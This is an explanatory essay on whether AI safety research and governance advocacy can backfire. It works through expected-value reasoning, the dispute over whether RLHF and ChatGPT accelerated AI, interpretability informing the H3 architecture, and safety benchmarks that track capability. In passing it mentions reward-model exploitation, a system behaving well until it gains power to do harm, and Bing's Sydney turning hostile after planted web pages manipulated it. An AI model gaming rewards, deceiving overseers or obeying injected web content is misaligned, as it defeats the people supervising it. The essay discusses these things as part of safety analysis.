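# Backfire risk in technical AI alignment research and in AI governance advocacy

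## What backfire means and how to judge the sign of a project

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, backfire risk is the possibility that work meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI will increase them. Those dangers include AI systems acting on goals nobody wanted, people using AI systems to do serious harm and, at the extreme, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Technical alignment research tries to reduce these dangers by making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and by detecting when they do not. Governance advocacy tries to reduce them by changing laws, government policy, company commitments or public opinion.

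Mechanistic interpretability is one example of technical alignment work. Researchers study a trained neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, to reconstruct the procedures the network has learned. They hope this will let them detect when a system is being deceptive. Another example is the safety evaluation, which tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them for harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts both as alignment efforts, although neither improves a system's behaviour by itself. A worrying result gives a developer grounds to stop, or to do more work before going ahead. Other techniques change behaviour directly, and many of these make a system both safer and more useful. For example, training on human preferences can improve a chatbot's summaries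 and also lead it to refuse harmful requests.

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other well-known people tried to shift opinion by signing a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Other advocates at the time proposed laws requiring licenses for the most capable AI systems, so that a regulator could block a release that posed more risk than society would accept.

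Some people who do this work fear that it does harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who rates the odds of doing good at little better than even but still calls AI safety a great cause to work in. Karnofsky explains his reasons at more length in *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on the subject. He worries both about AI systems taking over the world and about the wrong people taking it over, and a measure against one danger can worsen the other. He thinks giving a government new powers is not neutral, because nobody knows who will hold them later. Global health is easier in this respect because few people are working against it, though some would give it less priority.

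In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest field it recommends. Outsiders dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no settled reputation, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups whose interests conflict. By 2024 the worry was common enough to be a standard interview question in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study that asked people in the field which research direction would most reduce the risk from AI and whether it could backfire.

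### Backfire, failure and bad luck

A project backfires when it leaves the risk it was meant to reduce higher than it would have been without the project. Suppose a research group publishes a test meant to show whether an AI model is deceiving its users. If no company adopts the test, the project has failed: the group has spent money and time, and the risk is unchanged. If companies adopt the test and it catches dangerous models, one company may also use it to fix a fault that was putting customers off, and grow faster as a result. That growth is a harmful side effect, but the project is still worth having. The project has backfired only if it increases the risk overall, for example because the test misses the worst cases and companies release models they would otherwise have held back.

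A project can backfire through bad luck even when the decision behind it was sound. A group may run every check that a careful person would run before publishing a test, and a new type of model may then defeat the test in a way that nobody could have foreseen. 80,000 Hours leaves such cases out of its advice because nobody can do anything about them. The outcome alone therefore does not prove whether somebody chose well or badly.

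*Accidental harm*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines this related term as harm from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good. The term includes small side effects of good projects, which are not backfires, and excludes backfires that the people running the project foresaw and accepted as a risk.

### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual effect of a project is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody has taken charge and does not call, so the patient gets a beginner's care instead of a doctor's. The patient is better off than before the student arrived, but worse off than if the student had not stepped in.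 The overall effect could still be positive, because the ambulance is free to attend a more serious accident.

Karnofsky describes a research version of the same thing in *Quotes*. People get excited about an alignment method that does not work, and they try it instead of another approach that would have worked.

A project's counterfactual effect can also be close to zero. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their AI systems do what customers want. A foundation that pays for this kind of alignment work may only be funding what a company would have paid for anyway, in which case it deserves little credit for the benefits or blame for the harms.

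Often a project changes only when something happens. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a speed-up, a lasting increase in the pace of progress, from an advancement, a one-off shift of future progress to an earlier date. He warns that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements. If a breakthrough was bound to come, whoever makes it now only makes it happen sooner. He thinks farming is probably an example, since people in at least five parts of the world took it up independently.

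The same accounting applies to harm. Suppose a safety technique makes possible a product that competitors would have launched a year later anyway. The harm to count against the technique is only the harm from having the product a year early, not all the harm the product ever causes. A year may still matter a great deal if someone makes an irreversible decision within it. Because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, two informed people can disagree about whether a finished project helped.

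### Expected value and its sign

Before the event nobody knows which outcome will follow. The usual method is to weigh the counterfactual effect in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and to add up the results:

E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each v is the project's effect in one possible outcome, positive if the project lowers risk and negative if it raises risk. Each p is the probability of that outcome, and the probabilities sum to 1. E is the expected value.

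A project with a 60% chance of an effect of +10 and a 40% chance of an effect of −12, in arbitrary units, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 6 − 4.8 = +1.2. If the chance of success is 50% instead, the expected value is 5 − 6 = −1. For a gain of size G and a loss of size L, the expected value is zero when the probability of success is L/(G + L), which here is 12/22, or about 54.5%. Two funders who estimate the chance of success at 60% and 50% should therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether anyone should fund the project, even though their estimates are close.

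The riskier project's expected value is sensitive to the probabilities because its possible effects are large. Each percentage point of probability moves the expected value by 0.22, and the expected value is only 1.2. A modest project with a 60% chance of +2 and a 40% chance of no effect also has an expected value of +1.2, but at 50% it is still worth +1, and no change in the probability can make it negative. Misjudging the size of the loss can matter as much as misjudging the odds. If the riskier project's bad outcome is −15 rather than −12, its expected value at 60% is zero.

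Sign uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a project's expected effect is positive or negative, rather than how large it is. Someone unsure whether a project is worth +1 or +100 has good reason to support it, unless the money has a better use. If the project could instead be worth +1 or −1, they do not know whether to support it even if it costs nothing.

A project that will probably do good can still have a negative expected value. For example, a project with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −10 has an expected value of −0.1. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but adds that he has no properly considered view. Turning that 60% into an expected value would require at least a rough idea of how good the good cases are and how bad the bad ones are.

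### The published list of ways to do harm

Schmied drew up his list in June 2026 because he knew of no good inventory of the downside risks of AI safety as a whole. The closest was the paper by Guest and colleagues, which he found narrower. Two of his eight entries are about politics. The first is that governance measures can help or harm. Regulation may be bad, a measure may raise the odds of war between great powers or polarise opinion on AI, and centralising power helps authoritarians while spreading it helps people who would misuse AI. The second is that activism can turn people against the cause. Three more entries are about the safety field itself. Misleading or weak work may create false confidence or give companies respectability they have not earned. The field may lose integrity as it grows and becomes a profession. Safety work may also accelerate AI through its findings, its recruits,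 its funding or the attention it attracts.

The rest concern AI systems and who ends up in charge. Attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile. AI systems might have interests that count morally, which would make preventing human extinction less valuable and controlling AI systems more harmful. A takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI. The last is not backfire as defined here. If rule by AI would be better, a project that prevents it has still achieved its goal, and the mistake was in choosing that goal. 80,000 Hours likewise sets aside mistakes in choosing which problem to work on.

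Schmied left out some well-known worries, including the fear that safety measures slow down only the careful developers. He thought events had partly refuted this one, since Anthropic, a company with a reputation for safety, had taken the lead. One reader suggested adding the possibility that AI would prove beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work would have delayed the benefits and drawn talent from better uses. Another suggested that frightened people might turn to violence. Schmied did not think either was a major factor.

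A few channels matter most for comparing research with advocacy. Alignment research can make AI products more useful and therefore more profitable, yield insights that help developers build more capable systems, and lead to earlier or less careful releases. Advocacy can draw attention to the power of AI and contribute to a race to build it. It can also tie AI safety to one political party, produce rules that benefit the largest companies or do harm in other ways, and push development to actors the rules do not cover.

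### Whether faster progress leaves less time for safety

Most people who worry about these channels assume that the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time there is to make it safe. Someone who rejected this assumption would consider a project whose only effect was to hasten AI harmless, or even beneficial.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), explains the reasoning with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, the capability frontier is how capable the most advanced AI systems are, and the safety range is the level of capability that developers can handle safely. AI research in general pushes the frontier outward, and safety research extends the range. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems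 for safety work before the next one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

It is very uncertain how much time there is. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the late 2024 survey, that year was 2042. Researchers in the later survey gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation, and only about a tenth of those invited had replied.

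Ord calculates how the total value of humanity's history changes if all progress, not only AI, happens a short time δt earlier. Let v₀ be the value of a year at humanity's present level and v_τ the value of a year at the end of its history. If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, humanity loses δt at today's level and gains δt at the final level, a change of about (v_τ − v₀)δt. If progress itself causes the end, through some lethal invention, the end also comes earlier and the change is about −v₀δt. With v₀ at 1 and v_τ at 5, advancing everything by a year changes the total by +4 in the first case and −1 in the second. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains the same argument more plainly, comparing the loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.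 Critics of AI safety work usually describe a worse case, in which AI capabilities advance while law, institutions and safety research stay where they were.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* summarises an argument by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster progress may lower total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, spending five years there instead of ten reduces the total risk from about 9.6% to about 4.9%. The argument works when danger accumulates over time, as it does with a stockpile of weapons, but much less well when the danger comes from moving to a new level. People usually fear this second kind of danger from AI, because someone might build a system before anyone knows how to control it.

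Guest and colleagues record a milder objection, that safety research may be easier later, when researchers can see what dangerous systems look like and can use advanced AI to help, so the balance between safety and capabilities may matter less today. They reply that the balance will matter at some point, whatever the date. AI researchers at large disagree about the best pace of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Respondents were divided between faster and slower, with less support for large changes from the current speed, but 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it had.

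## RLHF and the commercial success of chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI, where several of them worked, later used it to build ChatGPT. Critics within AI safety argue that RLHF turned an awkward research tool into a product, and that the product drew money and competitors into the field. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work, has replied to them in detail. Unusually for such a dispute, both sides give numerical estimates of the harm.

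### How the method works

RLHF usually starts from a language model, a neural network trained on a huge collection of writing to predict text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the rest into three steps, which developers often repeat. First, people compare samples of the model's output and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict how highly a person would rate any output. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward, to adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

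Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a simple formula to get from comparisons to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. Training adjusts the reward model to fit its predictions to the recorded choices. It can then score outputs that no person has looked at, so a small amount of human judgement can guide a long training run.

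The reward model only approximates what people want, and a system can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore often penalize the system for moving too far from the original language model.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 paper was about video games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning had worked well where a programmer could write down the goal, such as a game score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg. A robot trained on a crude formula may satisfy it without doing what the programmer wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

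Christiano described his longer plan in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for this. He expected the basic method to have deeper problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it had the power to do harm. He wanted a working version so that people could start on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which uses AI assistants to help people with tasks too hard for them alone.

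An early attempt to apply RLHF to language models in mid-2017 was not promising enough to continue. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team then improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Colleagues applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more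 than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3.

Some of InstructGPT's gains were in safety. On tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it followed most harmful instructions, and when asked to be offensive it was more offensive than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also wanted alignment to reduce performance as little as possible, since developers might otherwise prefer unaligned models. Because such a method preserves performance, it is both easy to get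 adopted and good for business.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in almost the same way, adding conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant. It released the chatbot for free on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites some estimates that it had 100 million users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Microsoft was already building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing, through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

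### The charge

Before RLHF, language models were poor assistants. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers. InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, gave an explanation of the code that got a detail wrong. If this kind of behaviour kept language models from attracting paying customers, the people who fixed it removed a commercial bottleneck.

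Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this charge in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He did not think somebody else would soon have done the same work. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

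Habryka also complained that he had been making this prediction for two years. As he remembered it, Christiano and others had replied that if RLHF mattered that much commercially, people who wanted to make money would already be working on it. The success of ChatGPT counts against that reply, since a method can have great commercial value for years before commercial developers notice it.

### Christiano's defence

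Christiano rests his case on four main claims, one of which is that near-substitutes for RLHF existed. Developers could have trained models to imitate good human answers, which he thought worked nearly as well, and they could have fixed many obvious faults with cruder methods. If so, RLHF made the product only slightly better.

Christiano also thinks others were certain to develop RLHF eventually. The idea was not new in 2017, when he and his colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings. They described their own contribution as making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. Christiano added that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because he believed Schulman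 cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if convinced that it was speeding up commercial AI. He wanted examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's circle.

Casper and colleagues report that Google and Meta were also using RLHF by 2023. This shows that large companies will adopt the method once someone has demonstrated it, but not how long they would have taken to develop it on their own. The claim that they would have developed it anyway also weakens the case for RLHF as much as the case against it. Christiano responds that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a different way.

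Third, he argues that an early delay would largely have cancelled itself out. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and invested less. Once they discovered their mistake, they would have increased spending quickly from a low starting point, and progress would have been more sudden. Christiano would rather the training runs for the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so a week lost in 2018 matters much less than a week lost near the end. He compares holding back RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

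There is little evidence for or against this claim. It assumes that investment, if delayed, would later have caught up, but early success may instead attract money that attracts more money. It also assumes that governments and researchers would have made little use of the extra time.

Finally, Christiano argues that harder alignment work needed RLHF first. Debate and related proposals also train a system on a reward learned from expensive human judgement. Researchers who have never built the simple version can only guess how it will fail, and they will struggle to persuade others that the failures matter. But he concedes that the next steps came much later than he had planned. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work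 did not go well with GPT-3. He calls this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models.

### How many weeks of acceleration

Habryka's $10 billion figure refers to extra spending on AI across the whole industry, much of it inside Google, and not to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which happened to be the same size. In the exchange that followed, Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable, partly because he thought ChatGPT had only brought forward investment that would have come anyway.

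Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half the variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount.

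Christiano had worried that if every important cause of AI investment were assigned such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than investment actually varies. He then pointed out that his objection was flawed, because when causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. An effect of $10 billion is therefore quite possible for the most successful product of its time.

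An investment of $10 billion is 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, a share Christiano probably accepted. He guessed that such an increase in investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. If progress rose in proportion to spending, an extra 2% to 5% for one year would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. His estimate of less than a week therefore implies that extra money produces less progress per dollar than existing money. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

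He gives an even smaller estimate for his own work. In a footnote added much later, he guesses that his part in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress over that period by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, consistent with his summary of "a few days". He calls this a wild guess, and thinks it puts him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI but outside the top ten.

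Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly to building general systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously, which raised his average estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | AGI arrives earlier by |
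|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment for a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment in total | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, all effects | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT, all effects | 8–16 weeks |

The multiplier explains most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range, and the small chance of a much larger effect must account for the rest. The multiplier has very little support, because Habryka derived it from an older guess that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten AGI as a dollar spent on AGI research, and he described that guess as random and hugely uncertain.

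The multiplier depends on how broadly one defines AI investment. Another commenter doubted the total and thought the major companies would together invest nearer $50 billion in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would make the total $150 billion and ChatGPT's share nearly 7%. But if the total leaves out spending that has little to do with AGI, the average dollar in it matters more, and the multiplier should come down. Using a narrow total with a high multiplier counts part of the same effect twice.

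All these estimates except the one for Christiano's own work concern ChatGPT or the investment it attracted, for which RLHF deserves only part of the blame. Habryka gave it at least half, so his estimate for RLHF is at least 4 to 8 weeks. He was more worried that large companies he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories were now in the race, an effect that estimates in weeks don't capture.

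### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

How much blame RLHF deserves depends on how good ChatGPT would have been without it. The closest thing to a controlled test is in the InstructGPT paper, where Ouyang and colleagues compared their finished model with one of the same size fine-tuned only to imitate human answers. Contractors preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time. That is a clear win, but it measures how often people preferred an answer, not by how much, so a small improvement that everybody notices would give the same result as a large one.

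Christiano relied on a comparison between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train 003 but not 002, and he had seen only modest differences between them. Users who joined the discussion had different impressions. One who worked with the models most days had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Another had tested 002 in conversation and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

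The comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including their training text. More importantly, 002 also relied on human feedback. OpenAI appears to have trained it to imitate the model answers that human reviewers had rated highest, which some researchers consider a simple form of reinforcement learning. If 002 was nearly as good as 003, developers could have skipped the reinforcement learning step but would still have needed to collect human ratings of model output.

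Schulman's account supports the same conclusion. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to make ChatGPT. He said that several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close" but would have been hard work, and he described this alternative as a bit more like reinforcement learning. Christiano was therefore right that developers had a substitute, but it was harder to use than his phrase "nearly as well" suggests.

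Several people thought the real cause of ChatGPT's success was its interface. Anyone could use it for free by chatting with it, whereas OpenAI had designed its earlier service for software developers. Christiano thought people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT let them find out all at once. ChatGPT was also built on a better model, from the GPT-3.5 series, so Habryka was wrong to treat RLHF as almost the only change since GPT-3. Schulman said that adding a chat interface to the instruction-following model OpenAI had released shortly before would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, although that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. But OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning too, so his remark is evidence that the interface mattered, but it doesn't show that RLHF was unnecessary.

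The interface and the training may not be separate causes. A company that opens a chatbot to everyone has to worry about the worst things it will say. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful output. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how well it avoids bad answers. Comparing two models on ordinary questions would miss this effect.

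Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally tested whether a chatbot could succeed commercially without RLHF. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, which became hostile towards some users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was commercially unusable. If he was right, RLHF was what made chatbots viable products.

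Sydney is weak evidence of how well a chatbot could do without RLHF. Habryka's account of how Microsoft trained it came from guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, not from a statement by Microsoft or OpenAI, and he made his conclusion conditional on those guesses. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to manipulate it. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those had gone through full RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had done the training badly, in which case Sydney is little guide to how well a careful developer could have done without RLHF. Habryka agreed this was plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that more training of the same kind would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

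### How the case looks in hindsight

After 2022, RLHF became more useful to developers, and a set of methods that began partly as alignment research became an ordinary way to improve products. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, had gained about a hundred points on an Elo-style rating since its release. He said most of the gain came from post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF. On the scale used in chess, a hundred-point gain means winning about 64% of comparisons with the older version. Schulman expected companies to devote a growing share of their computing power to post-training. Better data and repeated rounds of user feedback also contributed, so the gain was not due to RLHF alone.

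Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recalled on ChatGPT's third anniversary that OpenAI almost didn't release it. He cites a Forbes report that the company's leaders shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on specialised products, then changed their minds in November after those products failed to catch on with staff. The RLHF research was already complete by then, so the timing of the boom depended on a business decision as well as on the research. Christiano thought one could reasonably call that decision very destructive.

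According to Willison, ChatGPT had 800 million monthly users by November 2025. That number helps explain Habryka's concern about the product, but it doesn't measure the harm done by releasing it in November 2022. Christiano thought the release of GPT-4, at the latest, would have shown people how good language models had become. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, most of those users would have arrived anyway.

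## Other ways safety research advances capabilities

Alignment research can also advance capabilities less directly than RLHF, which reached customers through a product. A discovery about how neural networks work may lead to a better design, and a method for supervising AI systems may also be useful for training them.

### An interpretability finding behind a new design

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word in a passage with the words before it. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the earlier text, and their computation grows almost in proportion to length. In 2022 they needed less computation in principle but were clearly worse at language.

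Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used interpretability research to look for the reason. Researchers at Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, and had argued that this ability accounts for most of a Transformer's skill at learning from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues gave small models two exercises that need the same ability. In one, the model is given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2". In the other, it has to recall what followed a special marker. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker exercise, while a model with attention scored 100%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular items and at comparing items across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and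 it also scored 100% on the marker exercise.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, a Transformer scored 20.6, the best earlier state space model 24.0 and H3 21.0. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical.

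But interpretability was only partly responsible for the H3 hybrid's advantage over the Transformer. Fu and colleagues also added two layers of attention to the earlier state space model, and that hybrid scored 19.8, so four-fifths of the advantage didn't depend on the new layer. The layer also drew partly on linear attention, an existing method for reducing the computation attention requires.

It is also unclear whether H3 mattered for the most capable systems. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and designs that help small models often lose their advantage as developers add computing power. One reply to the case study was that no design inspired by interpretability had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model. But designers kept using the research. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on how well efficient language models recall information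 from their input, cites both H3 and the work on induction heads.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers whether such findings can increase capabilities faster than alignment, and concludes that there is no general answer. Findings about induction heads, for example, describe how Transformers work, so they are useful to anyone who wants to check a Transformer or replace it.

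### Safety tests and methods of supervision

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. A safety benchmark gives them a score to improve, and the easiest way to improve it may be to build a more capable model.

GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. It was written for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. These experiments need questions that the supervisor cannot answer but somebody else can. The same questions are a good test of scientific ability, and developers now routinely report GPQA scores to show how capable their new models are.

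Oversight methods overlap with capabilities research even more than the tests do. Reinforcement learning works only if something can tell good answers from bad ones. A method that helps people judge work they could not do themselves may expose a deceptive answer, but it also lets a developer train a model on harder tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain in *Safetywashing* that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, or improving its mathematical ability. The paper treats many of these methods as repackaged capabilities research.

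The overlap between safety and capabilities research now extends to tasks whose results software can't check automatically, such as writing a research report. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) suggests that grading such tasks may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, expects most oversight research to be good enough to produce training data for today's models but not to supervise much more capable ones reliably. If he is right, most of this research will help developers commercially now but stop providing reliable oversight when it is most needed.

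### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models:

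capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. They compared the rankings using a Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

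| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
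| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting attempts by another AI model to get round its safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) concludes that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

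Small choices in how to score a benchmark can make a large difference. A well-calibrated model knows how often it is right. Suppose a model claims a confidence of c and is right with probability p. One common measure, the Brier score, has an expected value of:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to its answers scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the second gets a much better score because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

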